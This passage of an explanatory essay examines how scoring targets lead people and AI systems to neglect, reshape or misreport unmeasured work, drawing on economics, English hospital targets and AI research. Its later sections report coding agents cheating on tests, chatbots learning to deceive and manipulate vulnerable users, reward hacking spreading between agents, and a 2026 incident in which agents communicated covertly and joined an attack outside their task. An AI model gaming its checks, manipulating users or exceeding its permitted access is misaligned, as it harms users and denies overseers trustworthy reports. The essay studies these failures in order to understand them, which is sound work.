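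In *Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy*, Chlipala says that most programs inside a legible region would be easier to specify, because the requests for them would come from other programs with clear requirements. But he accepts that writing a specification for the whole AI economy would be "at least as hard as usual". His factories could also design and build more factories under the same rules. The specification would then have to limit how much land, water and power they use, and somebody would have to set those limits before the building started.

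## What targets do to work that is not measured

A factory's written promise and a hospital's fall count both leave things out. Whether the omitted things get worse depends on how people, organisations and AI systems respond to being scored on the rest. Economists had a theory about this long before AI oversight became a concern, and health services have since provided evidence on it.

### When the best bonus is no bonus

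Many employees get a fixed wage, although economic theory once predicted that employers would tie pay to results wherever they could measure them. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argued that this is because most jobs consist of several tasks, and a bonus for one draws attention away from the others.

One example is a dispute about whether US schools should pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

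In the simplest version of the model, an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on any other, and people enjoy work up to a point. They will work that much for a fixed wage and divide the time however the employer asks.

Suppose a teacher is happy to teach 40 hours a week for a fixed salary, and the value of those hours to pupils is:

value = √(hours on basic skills × hours on thinking skills)

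The school asks for an even split, so the value is √(20 × 20), or 20. The school then adds a bonus for test scores, which depend only on basic skills. Only hours spent on basic skills now earn extra, so the teacher moves every hour to them and perhaps works 50 hours to earn more. The value is now √(50 × 0), or zero. A smaller bonus would have the same effect, because teaching basic skills would still pay more. The school does best with no bonus, even if its tests measure basic skills perfectly.

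Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this result for a builder renovating a house. They think it helps explain why homeowners rarely offer a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays cause them a lot of trouble. A homeowner can measure how late the builder is, but not how careful the builder is or how good the builder's advice is. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buildings are more standardised and buyers can specify and check the quality.

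Few teachers would drop thinking skills completely. In a more general version of the model, the tasks compete only partly. If the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best reward for an extra hour of measured work is:

reward = B₁ − s × B₂

B₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one. The number s is how many unmeasured hours the worker gives up for each measured hour added. Suppose an hour of test preparation and an hour on thinking skills are each worth $40, and the teacher gives up half an hour on thinking skills for each hour of test preparation added. The reward should then be $20. If an hour on thinking skills is worth $80, the reward should be zero. If it is worth $100, the reward should be minus $10, so the school would want to discourage test preparation.

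The formula can also imply a large reward. If pupils who read well are easier to teach to think, s may be negative, and a bonus for reading then improves both reading and thinking. A noisy measure is a reason to keep rewards small, because it makes the worker's pay depend partly on luck.

The fast-food industry fits the theory well. At the time, companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Unlike a franchisee, a salaried manager who neglects the restaurant doesn't bear the loss in its long-term value, so a strong sales bonus would be riskier for the company.

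### Redesigning the job around the measure

An employer can also change the job, for example by forbidding activities that compete with the work. Many offices ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2 percent of working hours. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, such bans should be strictest where good work is hardest to reward. A salesperson on commission has a reason to get back to selling, so the company can let her organise her own day, while a bureaucrat on a fixed wage has no such reason and gets more rules. The employer may even forbid an activity that is more valuable than a permitted one if people would spend too long on it.

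Another way is to split the job. In the model, an employer with two equally capable workers gives one all the easily measured tasks and a strong reward, and gives the other the remaining tasks and a weaker reward or none. A school might have one teacher drill arithmetic for a bonus and another lead discussions on a fixed salary, so that the bonus doesn't draw anyone away from the discussions.

Here an employer reorganises the work to suit the measure and pupils may be better off, so rearranging work around a score isn't always harmful. But some tasks can't be separated. A factory worker paid per item can always trade care for speed on the same item. On a ward, a nurse may notice that a patient is confused while walking him to the bathroom.

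The advice to offer no bonus is harder to apply to AI. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed wage works because people will do some useful work without a bonus. Reinforcement learning doesn't work without a reward, so developers can't set it to zero, although they can also train an AI on examples of good work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes choosing an AI's reward as closely related to the employer's problem in that model.

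### What happens when a score omits something

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens if an AI keeps raising an incomplete score for as long as it can. Their model has four main assumptions:

- People value several features of the world, and would always like more of each.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another.
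- The score counts only some of the features, and nobody changes it.
- The AI eventually raises the score as far as the limits allow.

If the AI settles into a final state, every feature that the score omits ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the AI could reduce one of those features a little and use the freed resources to raise the score, so the state would not be final.

Imagine a world with two features, *a* and *b*, whose sum is at most 10. The world's value is √*a* + √*b*, but the score counts only *a*. Both features start at 2, which leaves 6 units of slack, or unused resources. Suppose the AI uses up the slack before it reduces *b*.

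| Stage | *a* (scored) | *b* (not scored) | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Slack used up | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| One unit moved from *b* to *a* | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Nothing left of *b* | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The score rises at every stage, so an overseer who watches only the score won't see that value peaked at the second stage. The AI never reaches the best available outcome, which was 5 of each, worth 4.47.

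People still end up better off than they started (3.16, up from 2.83) because *b* can't fall below zero and people in this example can live without it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers worse cases. It assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any given level of value. The AI will then bring value to or below any chosen level, however low, provided that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

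That could happen if we replaced √*b* with the natural logarithm of *b*, which falls without limit as *b* approaches zero. Value then starts at 2.11 and climbs to 3.52 as the AI uses up the slack. After that it drops, reaching about −1.44 when *b* is 0.01, and it keeps falling. Food is like this for most people, since they can manage with somewhat less but not with none.

The theorem gives no timescale. An organisation might have years of slack to use up, and someone might correct the score in the meantime. The paper proves that, under further assumptions, people can keep gaining if they revise the score often enough relative to how fast the AI changes the world. The model also treats neglect and reshaping alike, because *b* falls in the same way whether the AI stops looking after it or uses it up.

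So it matters a great deal how much slack real organisations have when they are given a target, and how soon they start taking resources from work the target doesn't measure.

### Waiting times in England

In the early 2000s, the government began to judge hospitals and ambulance services in England by a small set of targets, many of them for waiting times. It publicly rated each organisation from zero to three stars, and managers of the worst performers could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe this as targets combined with "an element of terror" and compare it with Soviet planning, which also seemed to work well at first.

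Reported performance improved sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to about 5 percent by the spring of 2004, although more people were coming. Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but some were reaching only about 40 percent. After the target began to count towards the star ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70 percent.

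In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, a BMJ article from the same year, Bevan and Hood list four possibilities when a hospital reports meeting its targets. Everything may be fine. The measured work may be fine while unmeasured work has become unacceptably bad. Staff may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose. Or they may have missed it and hidden the failure in the figures. The last three correspond roughly to neglect, reshaping and false reporting, and Bevan and Hood's longer paper has examples of each.

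| Target | What some organisations did | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance arrives within 8 minutes | "Corrected" late arrival times to under 8 minutes | False reporting |
| Emergency patient gets a bed within 12 hours | Put trolleys in hallways and called them beds | False reporting |
| Patient leaves the emergency department within 4 hours | Kept patients waiting in ambulances outside | Reshaping |
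| Same 4-hour target | Brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while inspectors were measuring | Neglect |
| New eye patients get a prompt appointment | Cancelled or delayed follow-up appointments | Neglect |

Inspectors found "corrected" response times in about a third of ambulance services. The share of calls classified as life-threatening also ranged from under 10 percent in some services to over 50 percent in others. Some of that variation may have been honest disagreement, but a service could also improve its figures by classifying a call it was going to reach late as less urgent.

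The relabelled trolleys are a less clear-cut case than the ambulance times. The new label would have described a real improvement if staff had moved the patient to a quiet space with a nurse nearby. A patient still in a hallway on the same trolley gains nothing from its new name.

The queue of ambulances is the best example of reshaping. The four-hour clock started when a patient entered the department, so a hospital could improve its figure without falsifying any times by making patients wait outside. Patients waited at least as long in total, and an ambulance couldn't answer another call until the hospital took its patient in, which may have delayed help for people who were seriously ill.

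The worst documented harm came from neglecting work that had no target. Follow-up appointments had none, and Bristol Eye Hospital cancelled over 1,000 of them a month to meet its target for new patients. A consultant there told a parliamentary committee that about 25 patients had lost some vision over two years because of the delays. Glaucoma patients, for instance, need regular checks because they can lose sight gradually without noticing. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, new and follow-up appointments used the same doctors' hours, so each hour moved to new patients was taken from more valuable follow-up care.

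Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the national improvement was real, because nobody had audited the figures systematically. The economist Carol Propper and her colleagues came closer to an answer in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008) by comparing England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but hadn't adopted England's published ratings and threats to managers. They found that long waits for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland.

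Their follow-up, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), looked for the damage the multitask model predicts and found no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from less closely monitored care, or that patients left in worse health. This is the strongest evidence here that a harsh target can work. It is consistent with the story from Bristol, though, because a study of average hospital outcomes could easily miss patients who slowly lost their sight while waiting for an appointment.

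English hospitals probably succeeded partly because they had slack. They were also receiving large increases in funding, so managers could shorten waits without taking as much from other patients. Scotland's health budget was growing too, so money alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two countries.

A waiting-time target also has an advantage over many other targets because patients care about the wait itself. Someone who gets a new hip after six months instead of fifteen is better off, whatever the hospital's motive.

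### Falls and patients kept in bed

In October 2008 Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most Americans over 65, stopped paying hospitals extra to treat injuries from falls during a hospital stay. The next year, the geriatricians Sharon Inouye, Cynthia Brown and Mary Tinetti warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that hospitals might respond by restraining patients or restricting their movement.

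Teresa Waters and colleagues tested the policy's effects in *Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions* (2015), using records from 1,381 US hospitals from before and after the change. They found no significant effect on falls with injuries (the odds ratio was 0.99, where 1 would mean no change in the trend). Two kinds of infection that Medicare had stopped paying for at the same time did fall relative to the earlier trend, bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes into a large vein) by 11 percent and urinary infections from catheters by 10 percent.

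The researchers noted that hospitals had well-tested ways to prevent the infections but much weaker evidence about how to prevent falls. That would explain the pattern, since a penalty does little if staff don't know how to improve. However, the infection result is disputed. Grace Lee and colleagues (2012) studied 398 hospitals and found that the same policy had no measurable effect on infections.

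If hospitals had started keeping many more patients in bed, falls with injuries should have become less common, at least at first. The flat trend is therefore mild evidence against a large, sudden change in how much patients moved. It doesn't rule out a smaller change, or one that came with better care in some hospitals and worse care in others.

Interviews with staff support the geriatricians' warning more directly. In *Impact of Fall Prevention on Nurses and Care of Fall Risk Patients* (2018), Barbara King and colleagues interviewed 27 nursing staff, who described intense pressure from administrators to reach zero falls. Nurses became afraid of falls, and some reshaped care by restricting patients' movement to protect themselves and their unit, even though they knew that walking was good for their patients. Interviews with so few people can't show how common this is.

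Hospital patients spend a lot of time in bed. Brown and colleagues (2009) fitted motion sensors to 45 older men in a veterans' hospital who could all walk before they were admitted. They lay in bed 83 percent of the time on average, and the typical patient stood or walked for 43 minutes a day. Medicare's refusal to pay can't have caused this, because the government funds veterans' hospitals directly, but people often cite the figure in arguments about fall penalties. Hospitals had other reasons to leave patients in bed, such as too few staff to walk with them, drips and catheters that kept them in place, and habit.

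Even measures that seem likely to restrict movement may not change the number of falls. Ronald Shorr and colleagues (2012) ran a randomised trial of bed alarms, which sound when a patient starts to get up, on 16 hospital units with 27,672 patients. The units that promoted the alarms used them on about 64 of every 1,000 patient-days, compared with 2 in the other units. Neither the number of falls nor the use of physical restraints differed significantly between the two groups.

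There is also good evidence that hospitals can keep older patients walking and still prevent falls. In 2015 Tammy Hshieh and colleagues combined studies of programmes that help these patients to walk, eat, drink, sleep and keep track of where they are. In the four studies that counted falls, the odds of falling were about 62 percent lower with the programme. But these programmes need staff or volunteers, while a nurse on a short-staffed night shift can raise a bed rail in a few seconds to keep a patient in bed.

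None of these studies measured how much patients walked before and after a fall penalty took effect. Tracking a few thousand patients with motion sensors, in hospitals that face a penalty and hospitals that don't, would give much better evidence about reshaping than another count of falls.

### Code that passes its tests

Software development is the closest comparison for AI. Programmers propose a change to a shared project in a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Automatic tests can check whether the new code does what someone asked, but they show little about whether other people will be able to read, extend or repair it.

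METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared automated tests with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). Its researchers gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The agent passed the projects' own tests 38 percent of the time. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

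Four of the 15 passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, while the original tasks took human developers an average of 1.3 hours. So the agent had done useful work, but less than the test results suggested.

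The agent did better at what the tests checked than at everything else, but it never saw the tests, so it couldn't have decided to neglect what they left out. METR suggests that developers' use of automatic scores in training may have favoured work that such scores can check. It didn't compare the model with one trained in another way, so the gap might have other causes. For example, the agent may have known less about each project's conventions than people who had worked on it for years.

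In a larger comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR adjusted the models' scores for this, so that an acceptance rate of 34 percent became 50 percent. Even after the adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their score on the automatic tests.

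Some of the rejected code was badly written, some broke other parts of the project, and some didn't solve the problem. The human authors had been able to respond to reviewers' comments when they first submitted their work, while the AI models got one attempt. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what AI can do.

The trend matters more to the multitask theory than the gap does. Maintainers seem to have liked each new model's code more as test scores rose, whereas they should have liked it less if training on tests had drained effort from everything else. Between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests didn't measure. Acceptance may have risen about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference shrinks and loses statistical significance when the comparison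 includes only the best model at each date. In terms of the worked example, *b* seems to have risen along with *a*, though perhaps more slowly.

Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, has since tried to score what maintainers look for. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects. A solution gets zero if it fails any requirement a maintainer would insist on. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 percent on the full set, 34.3 percent on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest.

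One task asked for a single function that would print every warning in a program. Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of that warning would go there.

These scores are low partly because Lu and colleagues chose difficult tasks, so they don't show how far test results overstate quality. The scores also predate the newest models, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has already moved to a second version of the benchmark.

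Passing a human review doesn't guarantee good work either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had accepted. Of 30 such changes, 18 delivered the gain, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code. Those tests may have helped check that the program still gave the same answers, but they couldn't show that it had become faster. A maintainer who saw many passing tests might have thought that someone had checked the speed.

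It isn't clear that this is a failing of AI in general. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared code written by five agents with code written by humans in real projects. On several measures of quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from humans. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier research in which nearly a third of agents' merged changes needed later repairs or restructuring, but that figure is hard to interpret without a matching one for human programmers.

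These studies are evidence of neglect at most. None of them reported an agent simplifying a project to make its tests easier to pass, but they weren't designed to find one. An agent that can't see its tests and stops after submitting one change has little opportunity to reshape the project.

### When targets helped and when they harmed

Targets did most good where the measured thing was valuable in itself, staff knew how to improve it, and they had the resources to do so without taking any from other work. English waiting times mostly met these conditions. Targets did most harm where measured and unmeasured work needed the same people, as at Bristol Eye Hospital, or where it was easier to improve the figure than the service, as with the ambulances outside emergency departments. The same set of targets produced both kinds of result, so there is no general answer to whether targets work.

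As support for the warning about AI, this evidence is much stronger on neglect and false reporting than on reshaping. The ambulance queues were a real case of reshaping and the nurses described another, but nobody knows how common either was. Reshaping may be rare, or researchers who rely on hospital records may be unable to see it because the records are accurate. The theory also gives no reason to expect an AI to stop where the English hospitals did. Doctors in Bristol counted the patients who were losing their sight and complained in public, although no target required this.

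## Whether learning systems change their surroundings to score better

What the AI on the hospital ward did in May would affect the patients it looked after in June, whereas a coding agent that submits one change and stops never has to work with the result. Recommender systems are in a similar position to the ward AI, since today's suggestions affect who comes back tomorrow and what they want to see. Researchers have tested whether learning systems exploit this influence, mostly in small simulations they built themselves.

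### When an algorithm changes its own inputs

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran the first direct test. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a learning system's inputs caused by its own outputs. For example, a crash-prediction model changes its own data if it warns drivers of a collision and they brake. Snow also changes the inputs of a model built on summer data, but that shift is not auto-induced because the model didn't cause the snow.

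Nobody would object to that, because the warnings are meant to prevent crashes. Other shifts do harm without helping the system's score. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to do badly than those without it. This was true in the model's data because doctors had treated the patients with asthma more aggressively. If a hospital had trusted the model and treated them less, they would have become sicker and the model's predictions would have been wrong.

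The experiments concern shifts that raise the score in unintended ways. Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts readers' clicks. The recommender is right 90 percent of the time for 100 readers and half the time for another 100, so its accuracy is 70 percent. If the second group stops using the site, accuracy rises to 90 percent, although the recommender is no better at predicting any reader's clicks. The site has also lost half its readers, which would have lowered a score based on total clicks.

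A system that could score better by changing its surroundings won't necessarily do so. Krueger and colleagues use separate terms for an incentive that exists, one that a system would learn to follow, and one that it does follow.

| The incentive is | Meaning | On the news site |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The behaviour would raise the score | Some readers are harder to predict than others |
| Revealed | With enough capacity and training, the system would learn the behaviour more often than chance would explain | Developers keep the recommenders that were most accurate over a month |
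| Pursued | The system does it | The recommender drives the hard-to-predict readers away |

An incentive can exist but be hidden from the learning system. A recommender that learns only from immediate clicks gets no feedback about who returns next week, so it can't learn that losing certain readers would improve its score. Even a revealed incentive may not change the system's behavior, perhaps because it is too hard to learn what drives readers away. The researchers worried that developers could reveal a hidden incentive by accident, just by changing how they train a system.

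### A prediction problem with a shortcut

They looked for this in a problem so simple that any system able to learn the shortcut almost certainly would. At every step, a learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, which both average zero. It pays a penalty for each, and the expected penalty is:

penalty = variance + (prediction − average)²

A learner that gives its best guess should predict zero for both numbers. If both variances are 1, its expected loss is 1 for each number, or 2 per step. However, whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, the variance of A drops to zero at the next step, so A is certain to be zero.

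| Strategy | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 0 for both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Predict just over 0.5 for B, first step | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Predict just over 0.5 for B, later steps | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Over ten steps, honest prediction gives a total loss of 20, while the shortcut gives about 13.5. The shortcut is a small example of reshaping. A learner that takes it predicts B worse than before and has learned nothing about A, which has simply become easy to predict.

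Ordinary training passed the test. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the error the learner has just made, and a higher prediction for B increases that error. The reduction in error on A comes a step later and does not affect the adjustment, so the prediction for B goes back towards zero.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an existing method for tuning learning systems. It trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. It then makes small random changes to settings such as learning speed. The researchers ranked learners by their penalty on the last step of each interval. If a learner's prediction for B has drifted above 0.5, A has been easy for it to predict, so it ranks well and the method copies it.

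With large populations, this training often failed the test, although the penalty was unchanged. The hospital chain that keeps the best scorer out of a hundred ward AIs selects in much the same way.

### Playing against one's own past

A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
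|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent an extra half point in the current round, whatever it did in the previous one, but lowers its next reward by a full point. An agent that always defects gets −½ a round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the agent to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means the agent has learned to give up immediate reward to improve its future situation.

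Agents again passed with ordinary training but often failed with population-based training that used many learners. Failures were more common when the intervals between selections were short, because the method then had more chances to select. Looking further ahead explains only part of the result, since some populations failed even when the interval was a single step.

The researchers' other explanation is a misleading correlation. Suppose an agent repeats its last move 90 percent of the time. When it defects, it has usually defected in the previous round too, so its average reward for defecting is 0.9 × (−½) + 0.1 × ½, or −0.4. When it cooperates, it has usually cooperated in the previous round, so its average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1), or −0.1. Cooperation looks better in the agent's records, even though defecting would have earned more in every round.

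To check this, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, without any population of learners. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. This happened only from a starting point that the researchers had chosen to favour cooperation, and otherwise the agent always learned to defect.

A remedy called context swapping moves learners between copies of the environment during training. If a learner makes one copy easier, it then moves to another, and its successor gets the benefit. In both simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to its level under ordinary training, though small populations with very short intervals still cooperated as much as 20 percent of the time.

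Swapping would do little to stop the ward AI from keeping patients in bed. In these tests, the learner accepts a lower score now for a higher one later, but the ward AI benefits immediately, because a patient who stays in bed today can't fall in the corridor today. Even a completely short-sighted system could learn to do this. Moving AIs between wards every week might make matters worse, because each AI would leave before its patients' lost strength showed up in its own fall count.

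### The simulated news site

For a more realistic test, Krueger and colleagues built a crude model of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the reader clicks on an article. Readers who like the top article become more likely to return. Their interest in that kind of article also grows, which imitates the finding that people are more inclined to believe a story they have seen before.

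The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time to predict clicks, with and without population-based training, and repeated the comparison in 20 trials. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. Typically, only one type of reader was left after a few hundred steps.

The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only relatively strong learners can pick up on the incentive. If that holds for larger systems, the problem would grow as recommenders improve, but the recommenders tested were tiny networks with a single layer of 100 units.

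Context swapping didn't help this time. Each copy of the site developed its own readership, so what a recommender learned on one copy could be wrong on the next. Swapping mainly made learning harder.

The researchers wrote this model's rules to make its readers change, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily real people change. It does show that a developer can increase a system's effect on its users by choosing a different training method, without changing how the system is scored.

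### Recommenders that look further ahead

Carroll and colleagues simulated a recommender that pushed users' preferences towards a single point, and measured how this affected the recommender's score. They also asked how much users would have valued the same content if their tastes had developed differently. One comparison judged the content by the tastes users started with.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the chosen items by users' original tastes |
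|---|---|---|
| Considers only immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Considers long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Considers long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its users were choosing things that had no value by their original standards. The penalty reversed this but lowered engagement by about 30 percent. Anyone who looked only at engagement would have picked the recommender that had changed its users most.

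Changed tastes aren't always a loss, since people discover new interests. The researchers therefore also compared these users with others who received random recommendations. The second group's tastes changed too, but they stayed more varied and drifted in a different direction, so the recommender system caused at least part of the shift in the first group.

Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which let a recommender score higher with them. They did this to demonstrate the incentive to make people predictable, and they warn that not every real platform will have that incentive. Their more practical result is that a model trained on 7,500 past interaction histories could rank the recommenders correctly. In principle, a platform could run the same check on its own records before releasing a new system.

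### Chatbots that learn from approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on simulated users' ratings, such as a thumbs up. The settings were meant to resemble ordinary use. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception to get good ratings.

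When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. That makes the problem hard to find by sampling. Even if a model manipulates every vulnerable user, a company that reads 30 randomly chosen conversations has about a 55 percent chance (0.98³⁰) of seeing no manipulation. Average satisfaction wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the manipulated users give the model high ratings.

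A model that picks out people who are already easy to manipulate is exploiting its surroundings more than changing them. It comes closer to changing them if it leaves a user with a belief that makes that user more likely to rate it well next time. The experiment used simulated users, so it can't show how often this would happen to real people or how long the effect would last.

### Do real users become more predictable?

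Nobody seems to have published a field study that directly answers whether learning systems change their surroundings to score better. The Amazon ratings and the sleep-reminder experiment are relevant to Russell's claim about social media, but neither measured whether people's behaviour became easier to predict.

Older studies have the same gap. A 2014 study by Tien Nguyen and others, cited by Krueger and colleagues, found that a recommender offered its users a narrower set of items over time. Having fewer items to choose from could make users' clicks easier to predict even if their tastes hadn't changed.

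Seth Flaxman and Sharad Goel's 2015 study of 50,000 internet users in the United States found that people who used social media and search engines more saw more opposing views, but the ideological distance between users was also greater. The greater exposure to opposing views fits poorly with the simplest account, in which algorithms shield people from disagreement. The study doesn't show whether these services push users apart, since people with strong views may search for political news more. Even if recommenders did make users more alike, that could be a side effect of showing everyone popular items that does nothing to improve the system's score.

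### Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise

Some researchers have made a predictable world the goal. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded agents for ending up in situations that resembled what they had already met. A statistical model estimates how likely the current situation is, given the agent's past, and surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability:

surprise = −log(probability of the situation)

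A situation with a probability of one half has a surprise of about 0.7, while one with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of about 4.6. The agent updates its model as it goes and learns to act in ways that keep surprise low.

Agents rewarded only for keeping their surroundings predictable learned to play Tetris and the shooting game Doom, keep a simulated humanoid on its feet, and escape enemies in a maze. In Tetris, clearing rows keeps the board nearly empty and therefore familiar. These environments would become chaotic if the agent did nothing, so keeping order largely meant doing well. Elsewhere, an agent could easily keep order without doing well. A hospital ward is more predictable when every patient is in a numbered bed than when people walk about, but this reward would not measure the difference in their health.

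*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applies the idea to a simulated agent that sets energy prices. The agent received its usual reward for managing energy use plus 0.12 times a reward for low surprise. Energy use became more regular than under the same agent without the extra reward.

Steady demand could be useful because it is easier to supply. The agent made behaviour in its surroundings more orderly because its reward favoured order. But the designers wanted this outcome, and the agent had no hidden way to raise its score. The experiments show that learning systems can make their surroundings more orderly, but not that they tend to do so when rewarded for something else.

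### How often agents cheat in 2026

There is far more evidence about recent AI agents, nearly all of it on how they behave in tests. The Gray Swan results that showed a wide spread between models also show large differences between models from the same company. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and the later Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 percent, far below the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are quite uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, but improvements this large suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

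Measured rates of cheating also depend on how carefully someone looks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes, the success rate was 26.1 percent. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs and 3.4 percent of successful ones. Those audits covered different runs, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference in how often models cheated, but anyone relying on them would have thought the problem was trivial.

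The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI model that reviews each run may miss some cases. The institute did not specifically prompt any of the models to cheat.

Cheating also spreads between agents that can see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. Agents learned that the team would accept any work that passed the visible tests. In the first round, when there were no earlier submissions, 33 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

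Agents still cheated after a cheat had been rejected. Most copied a cheat labeled "rejected," and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. The cheating also carried over to new work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had earlier seen an empty record.

In these teams, each agent's submission becomes part of the next agent's input, so this is literally auto-induced distributional shift. A single accepted cheat changed the behaviour of a whole group. But the results give no evidence that agents cheated to influence their teammates, and the tests stayed the same.

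### The agents that wanted to know their scorer

The most serious incident of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks with an automatic scorer. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

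METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many had tasks that an unintended flaw in the benchmark had made impossible, and they were looking for another way to pass. They had found a shortcut within hours, but they expected the scorer to disqualify any agent that had plainly used it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents went to great lengths to satisfy an overseer they had imagined from a published description of the benchmark.

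Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary under the same title that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agents' written reasoning was mostly about the automatic scorer. It also shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, and joined because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which an agent interested only in its own score would have had no reason to do.

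The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, so some of these findings may change. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the main message board. Still, the agents' motive fits the warning about scores uncomfortably well. Agents under pressure to pass put much more effort into understanding the measure than into the work it was supposed to represent, though for many of them that work was impossible.

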